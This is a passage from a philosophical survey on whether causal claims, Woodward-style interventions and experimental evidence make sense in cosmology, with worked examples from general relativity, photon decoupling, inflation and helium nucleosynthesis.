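Reutlinger denies that the conclusion follows from the premises. Woodward requires an intervention only to be logically possible. Even if the universe has no surroundings, we can suppose without contradiction that it had some and that an intervention came from them. For example, if the universe consisted of particles that obey Newton's laws, an extra particle could arrive from outside and change the velocity of one of them, and the laws would then determine everything that follows.

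One could answer that a universe with an extra particle is a different universe, so nobody has intervened on ours. Reutlinger replies that it would still be similar enough to tell us whether the counterfactual is true, and he doubts that interventionists want their case to depend on claims about the essence of the universe. A more ordinary difficulty is that the extra particle would keep attracting the other particles after the intervention, so it would affect the later state by a route that bypasses the earlier state, much as a body brought in to move the moon would also pull on the sea.

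A setting intervention does not require anything outside the universe to act on it, because we can set the model to a different total state and use the laws to calculate what happens next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Pearl's remark seems to assume a more demanding notion of intervention, although his own do-notation does not require one.

The calculation also works backwards in time, which weakens this reply. Suppose the universe contains a single particle, moving freely at 2 metres per second and passing the zero mark at noon. Ten seconds later it is at 20 metres. If we set its velocity at noon to 3 metres per second, it reaches 30 metres instead. But we can equally well set the later state, putting the particle at 30 metres with its velocity still 2 metres per second, and the same law implies that it was at 10 metres at noon. If being able to set a state and calculate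 the consequences were enough for causation, the later state would cause the earlier one.

Reutlinger argues that interventions on a closed universe are possible but do not establish causation there. He therefore rejects the open-systems argument, but not the view that fundamental physics lacks causes. He models his argument on Adam Elga's criticism of David Lewis. Lewis had hoped that small miracles would explain why the future depends on the past and not the reverse. Elga showed that, when the laws work in both directions, a small miracle after an event can change the past just as a small miracle before it can change the future.

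An interventionist could require interventions to act forwards in time. Reutlinger objects that this assumes the direction that Russell's followers need to explain. He objects similarly to the word "open", which means open to causal influence. Both objections are fair against anyone who wants to derive causation from physics without causes. They are weaker against Woodward's account of what causal claims mean, because he never claimed that it avoids causal terms.

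Reutlinger also suspects that Pearl's remark is about method. An investigator who wants to learn causes by experiment has to stand outside the system, but this doesn't show that a causal claim about the system would be meaningless. The objection works against the remark as Pearl put it, but less clearly against Woodward, because M1 is part of his account of what a causal claim means.

If neither the basic laws nor anything outside the universe gives causation its direction, the beginning of the universe might, as David Albert, Barry Loewer and Douglas Kutach propose. They combine the laws with two assumptions. The first is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, where entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements fit the same large-scale description. The second is that every microscopic arrangement compatible with that beginning was equally probable. Together,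 the laws and assumptions make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy rises, in line with the second law of thermodynamics. To find out what a star's explosion did, we describe the large-scale world as it was at the time, leave out the explosion, and work out what would probably have followed.

This account gives causation among large-scale events a direction without requiring anyone outside the universe. Reutlinger finds it attractive but thinks interventionists cannot simply adopt it, because it concerns what underlies causal facts, while Woodward's account concerns what causal claims mean. It also takes the universe's low-entropy beginning as a premise, so it can't be used to explain what caused that beginning.

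### Density and expansion in general relativity

Global-quantity claims face a different difficulty, which would remain even if the universe had an outside. It comes from the way Einstein's theory relates matter to geometry. The field equations are

G_μν = (8πG/c⁴) T_μν,

where G_μν describes the curvature of spacetime, T_μν is the stress-energy tensor, which describes matter and energy, G is the gravitational constant and c is the speed of light. It is tempting to read the right-hand side as the cause and the left-hand side as the effect. But for a simple fluid with density ρ, pressure p and four-velocity u, the right-hand side contains

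T_μν = (ρ + p/c²) u_μ u_ν + p g_μν,

and g_μν is the metric, the very geometry that matter was supposed to determine. Removing the pressure does not help much. Density is mass per unit of volume, and the metric determines how much volume a region has. This dependence is why Woodward, who discussed the example in 2016, suggests that no change in the stress-energy tensor could meet M1 to M4 with respect to the metric.

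For a universe that is the same everywhere, the field equations yield a much simpler one:

H² = 8πGρ/3 − kc²/a².

H is the expansion rate, ρ now stands for the total density of matter and energy, a is the scale factor, which grows in proportion to the distances between galaxies, and k describes the curvature of space. All the quantities refer to the same moment. Suppose we ask what would happen if the universe were expanding twice as fast today. With H at 70 kilometres per second per megaparsec and flat space (k = 0), the density is about 9.2 × 10⁻²⁷ kilograms per cubic metre, or the mass of between five and six hydrogen atoms. We can double H by quadrupling the density and keeping space flat. We can also keep the density the same and give space a negative curvature with a radius of about 8 billion light-years. These are different universes, in which galaxies would grow differently. The equation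 does not allow us to double H while leaving both density and curvature unchanged.

The moon's gravity raised a milder version of this problem, since doubling the moon's mass and moving it closer would affect the tides differently. But one could at least change the moon's mass without changing its distance.

Vervoort (2014), in *The Manipulability account of causation applied to typical physical systems*, argues that one of Woodward's assumptions fails in most of physics. Woodward assumes modularity, which means that an intervention can replace one equation and leave the others intact. Physicists usually describe a system with coupled equations, which share variables, and Vervoort denies that these are modular. On his view, a change in one variable spreads to all the others, so the only causal notion left for such systems is the total effect, and any causal direction has to come from time.

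One of his examples is a circuit in which a voltage drives currents through three resistors in parallel. If the voltage is 12 volts and the resistances are 2, 3 and 6 ohms, the currents are 6, 4 and 2 amperes, 12 in total. Doubling the voltage doubles them all. Vervoort treats the resistances as constants of the system, so nothing can change the first current alone. But an electrician can replace the 2-ohm resistor with a 4-ohm one. The first current falls to 3 amperes, the other two stay the same, and the total drops to 9.

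The circuit therefore seems to be modular if one model may vary what another treats as constant. Vervoort's argument also resembles the backward calculation from the tides to the moon's mass, in which solving an equation takes the place of intervening. His conclusion is more convincing for the expansion rate than for the circuit. No one could change the gravitational constant, and a universe that broke the equation for H would no longer obey general relativity, so we could not use that theory to predict what would happen next.

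Claims that relate quantities at different times are in better shape. General relativity also implies that matter slows the expansion:

(rate of change of ȧ)/a = −(4πG/3)(ρ + 3p/c²),

where ȧ is the rate at which the scale factor grows. Compare two model universes that start with the same expansion rate. One is practically empty, and the other contains just enough ordinary matter to make space flat. By the time distances have doubled, the expansion rate has fallen to 50 per cent of its starting value in the empty universe and to 35 per cent in the other. A cosmologist who says that matter slowed the expansion can mean this difference. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the two universes must also differ in curvature from the start. Whether that breaks M4 depends on whether one counts curvature as a separate cause or as a consequence of choosing the density and the expansion rate.

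Woodward's example therefore counts most strongly against the claim that density causes geometry at the same moment. It does not rule out that changing matter and geometry together at an earlier time, in a way the equations allow, would affect their later state.

### Treating part of the universe as given

A model of the whole universe is also a model of its parts. Smeenk and Benétreau-Dupin (2017), in *The Cosmos As Involving Local Laws and Inconceivable without Them*, point out that any open region of a solution to Einstein's equations, treated as an entire spacetime, is also a solution. The laws therefore apply to countless smaller regions, each with surroundings. Even the observable universe is such a region. Its edge is about 46 billion light-years away, and cosmologists generally expect space to continue beyond it.

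The physicist Lee Smolin posed a dilemma about testing laws. Physicists test laws on isolated systems, but no system is truly isolated, so every such test is approximate. A law applies exactly only to the whole universe, and a single case is too little evidence for a law. Smeenk and Benétreau-Dupin reply that physicists can start by treating a system as isolated, then correct the description as they include more of its surroundings. Whether this works depends on what the universe is like. If gravity in the solar system depended on the average expansion rate of the universe, laws that physicists had tested here would fail in regions that expand at a different rate. Cosmology's success so far suggests that we don't live in such a universe, although we could have. The same fact supports part-to-part causal claims, since these also require that we can describe a change in one place without first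 describing everything else.

Myrvold, in *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, argues that physical theories should allow this practice. He agrees that a fundamental theory should be able to describe everything, including the experimenter's equipment. He calls this the totalizing perspective. But he thinks any good theory should also permit a limited perspective, which treats some variables as exogenous and describes only how the rest respond. Perspective duality is the requirement that a theory allow both descriptions and that the two fit together.

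On this view, whether a variable is exogenous depends on how an investigator treats it. A textbook on planetary motion begins with the sun as a fixed source of gravity that the planet does not affect. In a later chapter, the planet also pulls on the sun, so the sun's position becomes endogenous, although the sun itself has not changed.

Myrvold's main example is the electromagnetic field. To find the effect of a current in an aerial, a physicist compares two solutions of the field equations for all of space and time, one with no current at any time and one in which the current is zero until somebody switches it on. The difference between the two fields is the effect of the current. The equations also have solutions in which the field changes before the switch is thrown, but physicists discard these as unphysical, often by appealing explicitly to causality. Myrvold takes this as evidence that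 physics relies on causal ideas. He adds that quantum field theory requires that an experiment not alter the chances of outcomes too far away for light to connect the two, and that this requirement goes beyond the symmetries of special relativity.

Determinism may put the two perspectives in conflict. From the limited perspective, the two histories are identical until someone throws the switch. But if the laws are deterministic in both directions of time, two complete histories that differ at any time differ at all times, so a universe in which the switch stays off must already have been different long before. Myrvold answers that the earlier difference can be far too small to matter. The outcome of a coin toss depends so sensitively on its starting conditions that two histories can be almost identical until the toss and then diverge completely.

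He takes from the physicist John Bell the example of a device whose output depends on whether the millionth digit of some input is odd or even. The output carries information about the past, but that information is very unlikely to matter for anything else. This satisfies M3, because a randomiser inside the universe always has causes, and M3 requires only that none of them also affect the outcome by another route.

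Perspective duality directly supports claims that one part of the universe affects another, and it gives some support to causal claims about global quantities. A cosmologist who calculates how much helium formed in the first few minutes can take the expansion rate as given, as the textbook does with the sun, and work out how the nuclear reactions proceed. The full description also includes the link between expansion and density, but the reactions barely affect the expansion, so the limited description remains a good approximation.

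It does not support total-state claims, because a total state leaves no variable outside it to play the part of the aerial. Myrvold also limits the demand to conditions in which physicists need exogenous variables. He allows that a theory of quantum gravity might permit a description in terms of space and time only under certain conditions. If those conditions failed in the very earliest universe, perspective duality would not guarantee causal claims about that period.

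### Photon decoupling as an intervention

The replies so far either leave the source of an intervention unspecified or find it in another part of the universe. Leconte-Chevillard (2024), in *Experimentation in cosmology*, argues more boldly that we can speak of experimentation in cosmology, despite the usual objections that the universe is too big to manipulate, that there is only one of it, and that its history cannot be repeated. The argument relies on Woodward's notion of intervention, which does not require a human experimenter. But Woodward and others took interventions to be exogenous, meaning that they come from outside the system they act on. Leconte-Chevillard therefore sets out the conditions under which an endogenous intervention on the universe would be a consistent idea, and argues that at least one event, photon decoupling, meets them.

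Photon decoupling is the event that released the cosmic microwave background. The early universe was filled with a hot gas of nuclei and free electrons, and light scattered off the electrons. As the universe expanded it cooled, and at about 3,000 degrees the electrons and nuclei combined into atoms, which scatter light far less. The rate at which a particle of light scatters is

Γ = n σ c,

where n is the number of free electrons per cubic metre and σ is the effective target area of each. If all the hydrogen had still been ionised 380,000 years after the Big Bang, a particle of light would have scattered about once every 6,000 years. The expansion took roughly 600,000 years to change distances substantially, so scattering would have been a hundred times faster. Once fewer than about one electron in a hundred remained free, most light could travel on without scattering again.

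We can apply Woodward's four conditions only after we say what intervened on what. One natural choice is to let the intervention I be the combining of electrons and nuclei, the cause X the scattering rate, and the effect Y the later clumping of ordinary matter. The pressure of trapped light had kept the gas from clumping until decoupling removed that pressure.

M1 requires I to override whatever had set X before. But temperature and density controlled the number of free electrons before decoupling and continued to do so throughout. The scattering rate fell because its usual causes changed, just as a barometer falls when the air pressure does. Choosing the light itself as X comes closer to meeting M1, since the gas had been shaping the light and then lost most of its influence. But this meets only half of the condition, because the light kept the value it had when it last scattered and nothing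 gave it a new one.

M2 comes closer to being satisfied. Each time a proton captures an electron, two free particles become one. This lowers the pressure of the gas itself, which affects clumping by a route that bypasses the light, but the effect is tiny because the light exerted far more pressure than the gas did.

The proposal seems weakest on M3. The density of matter and the expansion rate helped determine when the atoms formed and affected how quickly matter clumped afterwards. They are therefore common causes of the supposed intervention and its supposed effect, just as air pressure is a common cause of the dial's reading and the storm. M4 holds only approximately, because decoupling took on the order of a hundred thousand years, during which the universe kept expanding and dark matter, which does not scatter light, kept clumping.

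Photon decoupling therefore isn't an intervention by Woodward's original standard. This doesn't refute Leconte-Chevillard, who aims to define a different notion, and natural experiments on Earth often meet the four conditions only roughly. But any replacement needs a condition that rules out what M3 rules out. Without one, every large change in the history of the universe would count as an intervention on whatever came later.

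Decoupling is a better candidate for a cause and an effect, and a setting intervention is enough to show what depended on what. If we keep all the hydrogen in the model ionised and change nothing else, the expansion still thins out the electrons, but scattering becomes slower than the expansion only after about 50 million years. So the formation of atoms made light decouple more than a hundred times earlier than it otherwise would have. This claim relates one part of the universe to another, gas to light, even though the change happened everywhere at nearly the same time.

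### Inflation and the uniform sky

The most prominent claim about a global quantity in cosmology is inflation, a hypothetical burst of accelerating expansion in the first tiny fraction of a second. Alan Guth proposed it in 1981, partly to solve the horizon problem. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, but without inflation, regions of the early gas now more than about two degrees apart in the sky could not have exchanged light or heat before decoupling. Their equal temperatures would then look like a coincidence. With inflation, everything we can see came from a patch small enough for its temperature to have evened out before inflation began.

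Phil Dowe and Dayal Wickramasinghe argued in a conference talk that cosmologists do make causal inferences and give causal explanations. The abstract appears in *Philosophy of Cosmology III* (2019), part of the German Physical Society's programme. They also argue that attempts to extend the idea of intervention to the cosmic scale capture these explanations better, in some ways, than Lewis's theory of counterfactuals. Their examples are inflation's explanation of the expansion rates, the current acceleration of the universe, and Guth's solution to the horizon problem.

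Inflation looks awkward for Lewis, who favours imagined worlds that match ours exactly over as much of history as possible before a small miracle makes them diverge. A miracle that prevented inflation would have to happen so early that there would be almost no earlier history to match. An interventionist can instead change the expansion in the model while keeping a specified starting state.

The claim that inflation caused the sky's uniform temperature is incomplete without a description of the universe before inflation. If the universe was uneven then, the sky's temperature would be uneven without inflation, so inflation is a cause of its uniformity. If the universe was already uniform, the sky's temperature would be much the same without inflation, so inflation made little difference.

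A more careful claim would be that inflation makes today's sky less sensitive to how uneven the initial state was. Without inflation, an intervention that made the initial state more uneven would show up in the sky today, but with enough inflation it would hardly show, provided that inflation could begin. This claim has a clear meaning on Woodward's account and does not require us to know how uneven the initial state was.

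Cosmologists may want more from inflation than a causal claim about what would follow from a given beginning. Marc Holman argued that the usual arguments about flatness and horizons concern the single problem of how improbable perfectly regular universes are among all the spacetimes that general relativity allows. He concluded that a dynamical process such as inflation is by nature unsuited to solving it. Even if Holman is right, inflation could still have smoothed the sky, because a causal claim of this kind can be true however improbable the beginning was.

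## Whether experiments give better grounds than observations

Woodward's account gives causal claims the same kind of content in cosmology as in medicine, but a person can understand the claim that inflation smoothed the universe without having good reason to believe it. An experiment here is a study in which researchers deliberately change the thing they are studying. Medical researchers can run trials and cosmologists can't, so if experiments generally give better grounds than observations, cosmologists are at a permanent disadvantage. However, an intervention in Woodward's sense can also occur naturally, without anyone experimenting.

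### Hacking on astronomy

The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking took the harshest view of astronomy, concluding that it is not a natural science at all. He held that scientists are entitled to believe in electrons because they can spray them at a target and use them to produce effects elsewhere. Nobody can use a distant galaxy that way, and Vaynberg (2024), in *The Light of the Dark*, quotes Hacking's remark that experimenting on galaxies is "science fiction". In 1989 he wrote that experimental science creates phenomena, meaning that it produces regular effects in isolation from the complications of nature. In astrophysics, as Boyd and Matthiessen quote him in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, "we cannot create phenomena, we can only save them". Saving phenomena means building a model that fits the appearances.

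Hacking's main example was the gravitational microlens, a compact mass that bends and magnifies the light of whatever lies behind it. If space were full of lenses that nobody could detect, astronomers could never tell how much of an object's brightness was its own. Anderl (2015), in *Astronomy and Astrophysics in the Philosophy of Science*, replies that the example is outdated. As a lens passes in front of a source, the source brightens and fades in a way astronomers can now distinguish from changes in the source itself. They also use lensing to detect dark matter, which the philosopher Dudley Shapere counted as using one cosmic phenomenon to investigate another.

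Some of Hacking's critics go further and claim that astronomers do experiment. Sandell (2010), in *Astronomy and Experimentation*, argues that they do so even by Hacking's own account, and Vaynberg also concludes that they carry out interventionist experiments. According to Anderl, part of Sandell's case is that stars act on detectors, and astronomers use this influence to generate stable results. This is a fair answer to someone who doubts that stars are real, but it gives less support to causal claims about stars. An astronomer who adjusts a detector learns how the detector responds to starlight, without changing the star's mass.

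### Okasha's argument

Okasha (2011), in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws*, offers a more precise reason to prefer experiments. He treats degrees of belief as probabilities that a rational person updates on new information, as Bayesians do, and considers hypotheses of the form "all Fs are G". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a hypothesis H entails a prediction e, and neither is certain to be true or false. Then learning e and nothing else makes H more probable, because P(H | e) = P(H)/P(e), which is larger than P(H).
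2. A rational person has to update on everything she learns, including whatever goes beyond the prediction.
3. "All Fs are G" does not entail that some object is both F and G. It entails only that the object is G if it is F.
4. An observer typically comes across an object and learns that it is both F and G. This is more than the hypothesis entails, so it need not make the hypothesis more probable.
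5. An experimenter makes an object F, and therefore knows that it is F before finding out whether it is G. Given that knowledge, the hypothesis does entail that the object is G.
6. So finding that the object is G always supports the hypothesis for the experimenter, but not always for the observer.

A puzzle about hats shows why the second premise matters. Four men leave a party with hats taken at random, and the hypothesis is that none of them has his own. The probability of this is 9/24, or 0.375. If we learn only that the first three men have the wrong hats, as the hypothesis predicts, the probability rises to 9/11, or about 0.82. If we learn instead that the first man has the second's hat, the second has the third's and the third has the first's, the same three predictions are true, but the probability falls to zero because the fourth man must have his own hat.

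The fourth premise can seem odd, since a black raven looks like evidence that all ravens are black. Suppose a forest has 100 birds, and it is equally likely that 10 are ravens, all black, or that 50 are ravens, 45 black and 5 white. Someone catches a bird at random and it is a black raven. The chance of this was 10 per cent if all the ravens are black and 45 per cent otherwise, so the probability that they are all black falls from 0.5 to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.45) = 0.18. Suppose instead that a sanctuary holds a random selection of the forest's ravens, and a visitor looks at one of them. The chance that it is black is 100 per cent if all the ravens are black and 90 per cent otherwise, so if it is black, the probability that they all are rises from 0.5 to 1/1.9 = 0.53.

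Okasha considers the objection that the order in which a Bayesian learns facts makes no difference to the final probability. In the forest, learning that the bird is a raven lowers the probability to 0.17, and then learning that it is black raises it to 0.18, the same final figure as before. He replies that making something F does not teach us that it was already F. Someone who adds salt to pure water to test whether impure water boils above 100 °C knew beforehand that the water was pure. The forest example supports this reply, because catching a raven by chance is evidence that ravens are common, which counts against the hypothesis, while choosing or making a raven provides no such evidence.

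But the sanctuary visitor has the same advantage as an experimenter without changing any bird. Okasha accepts this and proposes to call the visit a rudimentary experiment. He says the same of Arthur Eddington's 1919 expedition to Principe, which used a solar eclipse to measure how far the sun's gravity deflects starlight. Boyd and Matthiessen point out that scientists who collect data nearly always put themselves in a favourable position on purpose, so with this concession the argument supports planned observation as much as manipulation.

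The argument also concerns generalisations, which can be true without being causal. Someone who visits only places where the barometer has just fallen can confirm that storms usually follow without having any evidence that the barometer causes the storms.

### Removing confounders

More importantly, an experiment breaks the link between a supposed cause and its confounders. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of school spending. Rich parents can afford expensive schools, and their children also do better in exams for reasons unrelated to school. Suppose each extra £1,000 a year that a school spends on a pupil adds 2 points to the pupil's score, and a rich home adds 10. If poor children go to schools that spend £5,000 and average 50 points, rich children at schools that spend £8,000 will average 66. Anyone who attributes the whole 16-point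 gap to spending will conclude that each extra £1,000 adds more than 5 points. If a lottery assigned the children to schools, both kinds of school would have about the same proportion of rich children. The gap would shrink to about 6 points, which gives the correct figure of 2 points per £1,000.

A lottery balances wealth and every other characteristic the children bring with them, including those nobody has measured or thought of. Only chance differences remain, and these shrink as the groups grow.

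In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy argue more broadly that experiments are powerful because they combine control with specimens, meaning typical examples of the thing researchers want to understand. For example, Isaac Newton isolated a beam of sunlight, passed it through two prisms, and varied the angle of the first as often as he liked. Because the beam was ordinary sunlight, what he learned applied to sunlight in general. Computer models allow control but are not specimens. Currie and Levy argue that natural experiments, which do involve specimens, seldom repeat often enough to show in detail how one variable depends on another.

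Currie and Levy grant that some natural events repeat. Flowering plants have evolved into parasites many times independently, and biologists can compare these lineages much as they would repeated trials. Currie and Levy also accept that preparing an object for the laboratory can make it less typical, which would weaken the conclusion.

### The case for parity

Boyd and Matthiessen argue that the difference between experiment and observation has no general bearing on how well scientists know things. They count one method as better than another if its results reliably rule out more of the hypotheses under consideration. In their view, it helps to have a clear signal, a good understanding of whatever else contributes to the data, and a wide range of conditions. Manipulation is one way to get these, but a longer exposure also gives a telescope a clearer signal without affecting the star. Observation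 can also provide repetition, since cosmic rays reach the earth more often than physicists could produce them.

Astronomers can also imitate a control group. One team compared active galaxies, which are highly luminous at radio wavelengths, with inactive ones of similar shape and brightness, and avoided choosing the inactive galaxies by spectral features that might bias the comparison. This deals with the confounders astronomers know about, but random assignment would also deal with unknown ones. Boyd and Matthiessen concede that random assignment is most valuable where researchers know least about confounders. They also accept that creating conditions that never occur naturally is a clear advantage for some purposes.

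They even describe a case, from the work of Peter Spirtes and colleagues, in which observation does better. Observation can distinguish two causal structures that an intervention on X cannot, because the intervention cuts X off from a hidden common cause, removing the evidence of it. The case must involve more than whether X affects Y, since an ideal intervention on X would answer that question. But it shows that interventions can hide other parts of a causal structure. For example, someone who had only seen barometers with their needles nailed in place would never discover that air pressure moves the needle.

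Boyd and Matthiessen add that an experiment's superiority in principle doesn't help scientists choose a method if no one could ever perform the experiment. They are right about choosing methods, but a cosmologist also has to decide how confident to be, and knowing which alternatives an impossible experiment would have excluded helps with that.

One argument for experiments is that scientists need deliberate manipulation to discover causal structure. Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, answers it with John Snow's study of cholera in London. In the epidemic of 1854, two companies supplied water in the same part of the city, one from the Thames upstream of London and the other from a stretch polluted with sewage. Snow counted 315 deaths for every 10,000 houses that took the polluted water, and 37 for every 10,000 that took the cleaner water. Mikhalevich argues that the results would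 have been the same if Snow had assigned the water himself. Such an experiment would not have revealed the bacterium responsible either, so it is unfair to dismiss his evidence as a mere correlation because it left the mechanism unknown.

Snow's comparison of the two water companies' customers seems right, provided that a household's water company was unrelated to its wealth or living conditions. Snow had good reason to think so, because the two companies' pipes ran down the same streets. If he had assigned the water by lottery, he would not have needed to know where the pipes ran.

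The other argument is that manipulation yields better evidence. Mikhalevich replies that Okasha's reasoning depends on knowing that an object is F before checking whether it is G, however one came to know it. Many experimenters find their Fs instead of making them. For example, to test whether socially intelligent animals reason well about causes, researchers choose species they already know are socially intelligent. She grants that manipulation is convenient, because scientists needn't wait for something to happen, and that it gives them access to things that would never happen by themselves, such as the creation of some particles. But she regards convenience as a practical advantage, and notes that telescopes and other instruments also provide access.

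Mikhalevich's own example of an experiment's convenience suggests that the advantage of experimenting can be more than practical. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth wanted to know whether baboons keep track of one another's rank. They played recordings in which a high-ranking baboon seemed to submit to a lower-ranking one, and the listeners looked towards the sound for longer than usual. Mikhalevich thinks that patient observers could have obtained equally strong evidence from real reversals of rank. But other baboons might stare at a real reversal because of whatever caused it, such as an injury, and using recordings ruled out that explanation.

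Astronomers rarely have a natural experiment as good as Snow's. Anderl describes the universe as a "cosmic laboratory" that contains similar objects at many ages and in many environments, but concedes that it is hard to find groups that nature has assigned as if at random. Astronomers could, for example, compare dense clumps of gas that are just short of collapsing under their own gravity with clumps in the same cloud that have just begun to collapse, but sorting the clumps into these groups already takes a good deal of theory. Distant objects also look fainter and less sharp, so the ones that astronomers can study may be unusual. Anderl concludes that the cosmic laboratory mostly provides quasi-experiments, in which the groups differ in several ways and researchers have to use statistics, models and simulations to rule out the other differences as explanations.

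### Why observation can reveal causes at all

In the barometer example, someone who records both the pressure and the reading can discover, without touching the dial, that the reading does not cause storms. On low-pressure days, storms are equally common whether or not the barometer fell, and the same is true of other days. Averaging over the two kinds of day gives a 50 per cent chance of a storm for either reading, the same result as in the experiment with the nail and the random number generator.

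This calculation assumes that pressure is the only common cause of the reading and the storms. It also requires an imperfect barometer, because a perfect one would never read high on a low-pressure day and there would be nothing to compare. Whatever occasionally makes the needle stick replaces the nail, and it must have no connection with storms. If damp air both jammed the needle and brought storms, the comparison would be misleading.

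Papineau makes independent disturbances like the sticking needle the basis of a theory of causation. In his example, weight W and anxiety A both raise blood pressure H:

W = e₁, A = e₂, H = W + A + e₃.

(The coefficients here are 1 for simplicity.) The e terms are exogenous. They stand for everything else that affects each variable, and they are statistically independent of one another. Algebra also allows us to put blood pressure first and calculate the others from it:

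W = H − (e₂ + e₃), A = H − (e₁ + e₃).

Both terms in brackets contain e₃, so they are no longer independent. Papineau thinks this is the difference between the right causal order and the wrong one. On his theory, X causes Y if and only if Y depends on X, directly or through other variables, in a system of laws that we can arrange in order with independent exogenous terms. The equation alone does not rule out calculating the moon's mass from the tides, but this theory would explain what is wrong with doing so.

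The theory also explains why correlations are evidence. If two variables depend on separate sets of independent terms, they can't be correlated. A correlation between variables in such a system therefore means that one causes the other or that they have a common cause. Observers still have to find out which. If social class made people anxious and also raised their blood pressure, anxiety and blood pressure could be just as correlated even if anxiety had no effect on blood pressure. Papineau accepts that researchers must include every common cause before they can draw a definite conclusion.

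He also discusses correlations without any causal link. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen since 1800, and two steady trends will correlate whatever their causes. The same problem arises in cosmology, where many quantities change steadily with the age of the universe.

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward, in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*, agree that independence is crucial but do not try to reduce causation to it. They ask which features of the actual world make causal reasoning successful. For example, many variables are statistically independent, natural processes often act as interventions, and one causal relationship can often change while others stay the same. Their explanations of these features are partly physical. One is that gravity and electromagnetism weaken with distance and ordinary matter is electrically neutral, so most objects have little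 effect on one another.

Experimenters rely on the same features. Tossing a coin to assign patients to a treatment works only because the toss has no connection with the patients' health. If hidden common causes linked experimenters' choices to their results everywhere, no one could learn anything from a trial. Weinberger and colleagues also allow that these features may be missing in places. In general relativity, for example, it may be unclear what would happen if we removed the matter from a region, because the equations allow more than one empty spacetime.

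Experiment and observation therefore depend on the same kind of independence. An experimenter can often produce it, while an observer has to find it and justify believing in it. Describing the difference this way seems better than ranking the two methods, and it explains why observation can be nearly as good as experiment in one field and much worse in another.

### An instrumental variable in place of a lottery

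An observer who cannot measure a confounder may still find a source of variation in the cause that is independent of it. Suppose the government gives some school districts a grant that raises spending by £1,000 per pupil, and half the families are rich both in those districts and in the rest. With the figures used earlier, pupils average 60 points with the grant and 58 without it. The grant is an instrumental variable, so dividing the difference in scores by the difference in spending gives the correct answer, 2 points per £1,000, even if nobody knows which families are rich.

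Without a lottery, an observer has to assume that the grant has no connection with wealth. If 70 per cent of families were rich in the districts with grants, average spending would differ by £1,600 and scores by 5.2 points, and the estimate would be 3.25. The grant must also affect scores only through school spending. If it came with free laptops that added a point, the original comparison would give 3. These two cases violate Woodward's conditions M3 and M2 respectively. Data on grants, spending and scores would not reveal either problem, so the observer needs to know how the government chose the districts and what else it gave them.

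An ideal intervention meets all four of Woodward's conditions by definition, although researchers have to check that a real manipulation does so. An observer has to establish the equivalent in other ways:

| What an intervention secures | What an observer must establish by other means |
|---|---|
| X no longer depends on its usual causes (M1) | Some of the variation in X comes from a source unrelated to the confounders, or remains after holding them fixed |
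| The change affects Y only through X (M2) | The source of variation in X has no other route to Y |
| Whatever changes X shares no cause with Y (M3) | No important common cause is missing from the analysis, or the source of variation is independent of all of them |
| Other causes of Y stay as they were, except those that X itself changes (M4) | Other contributions to Y are known, or too small to matter |
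| If Y changes, X is the cause and Y the effect | The order of events, or a pattern of independence, shows which is the cause |
| Repeated interventions can set X to chosen values | Nature supplies enough separate cases over a wide enough range, and the way of selecting them does not create the correlation |

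## How cosmologists test causal claims without experiments

Cosmologists rarely find natural experiments, such as a lottery or a grant that reached some districts and not others. Instead, they use laboratory-tested physics to calculate what would have happened if some quantity had been different, and compare the results with what they observe. One of their best-supported causal claims is that more types of light neutrino would have left the universe with more helium. Physicists know of three types of neutrino, which are particles with very little mass that seldom interact with anything else.

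### From neutrinos to helium

In the first second after the Big Bang, protons and neutrons constantly turned into one another by reacting with electrons, neutrinos and their antiparticles. A neutron is slightly heavier than a proton, so neutrons were rarer. De Baerdemaeker (2020), in *Cosmology*, gives the ratio of neutrons to protons as

n/p = exp(−Q/kT),

where Q is the energy equivalent of the difference in mass, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The ratio fell as the universe cooled. At roughly ten billion degrees the expansion began to pull particles apart faster than they could react, and the conversions stopped. Physicists call this freeze-out. It left about one neutron for every five protons. Over the next few minutes some of the neutrons decayed into protons, until the universe was cool enough for a proton and a neutron to stay together as a deuterium nucleus. By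 then the ratio was about 1/7, and nearly all the remaining neutrons soon ended up in helium.

To see how much helium this makes, take 2 neutrons and 14 protons. The neutrons join 2 of the protons to form one helium nucleus, and the other 12 protons remain as hydrogen. Helium therefore contains 4 of the 16 particles, and its share of the mass is

Y = 2(n/p) / (1 + n/p) = (2/7) / (8/7) = 0.25.

A fourth type of neutrino would have added to the density of the early universe, and a denser universe expands faster. Yeh, Olive and colleagues (2026), in *The LBT Yp Project V*, give the density before freeze-out as proportional to

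(2 + 7/2 + 7N/4) T⁴,

where the terms in the bracket stand for light, for electrons and positrons, and for N types of neutrino. Going from three types to four raises the bracket from 10.75 to 12.5, or by 16 per cent. The expansion rate varies as the square root of the density, so at any given temperature the universe would have expanded 8 per cent faster.

Faster expansion would have preserved neutrons in two ways. The reaction rate is roughly proportional to the fifth power of the temperature and the expansion rate only to the square, so freeze-out would have happened at a temperature about 2.5 per cent higher, leaving 0.208 neutrons per proton instead of 0.200. The universe would also have taken about 6 per cent less time to cool to the point where deuterium survives, so fewer neutrons would have decayed. Together they would have raised the helium fraction from 0.25 to about 0.263.

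Yeh and colleagues calculated a more exact result with a computer model of the nuclear reactions. With everything else at its measured value, the helium mass fraction Y is 0.2467 × (N/3)^0.163, where N is the number of neutrino types. Raising N from three to four increases Y by 0.012, to 0.2586.

### Counting neutrino types

In 1977 Gary Steigman, David Schramm and James Gunn used this reasoning in reverse, to limit the number of neutrino types from the amount of helium. Stars make helium and destroy little of it, so the amount seen today is an upper limit on the amount left by the Big Bang. Too many types of neutrino would have produced more than that. They concluded that there were at most seven types of lepton, the family of particles that includes the electron, each with its own neutrino. By the modern formula, seven types would give a helium fraction of 0.28, so even a rough measurement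 was enough to rule out many more than seven. Leconte-Chevillard (2026) tells this history in *The Poor Man's Accelerator*.

Physicists made a direct count more than a decade later at LEP, the Large Electron–Positron collider at CERN. LEP produced Z bosons, heavy particles that decay almost at once, sometimes into neutrinos that escape the detectors. Each additional type of neutrino gives the Z another way to decay, which shortens its life. Yeh and colleagues quote a current value from the LEP data of 2.9963 ± 0.0074 types. (A neutrino that was very heavy, or that did not interact with the Z, would not show up in this count.)

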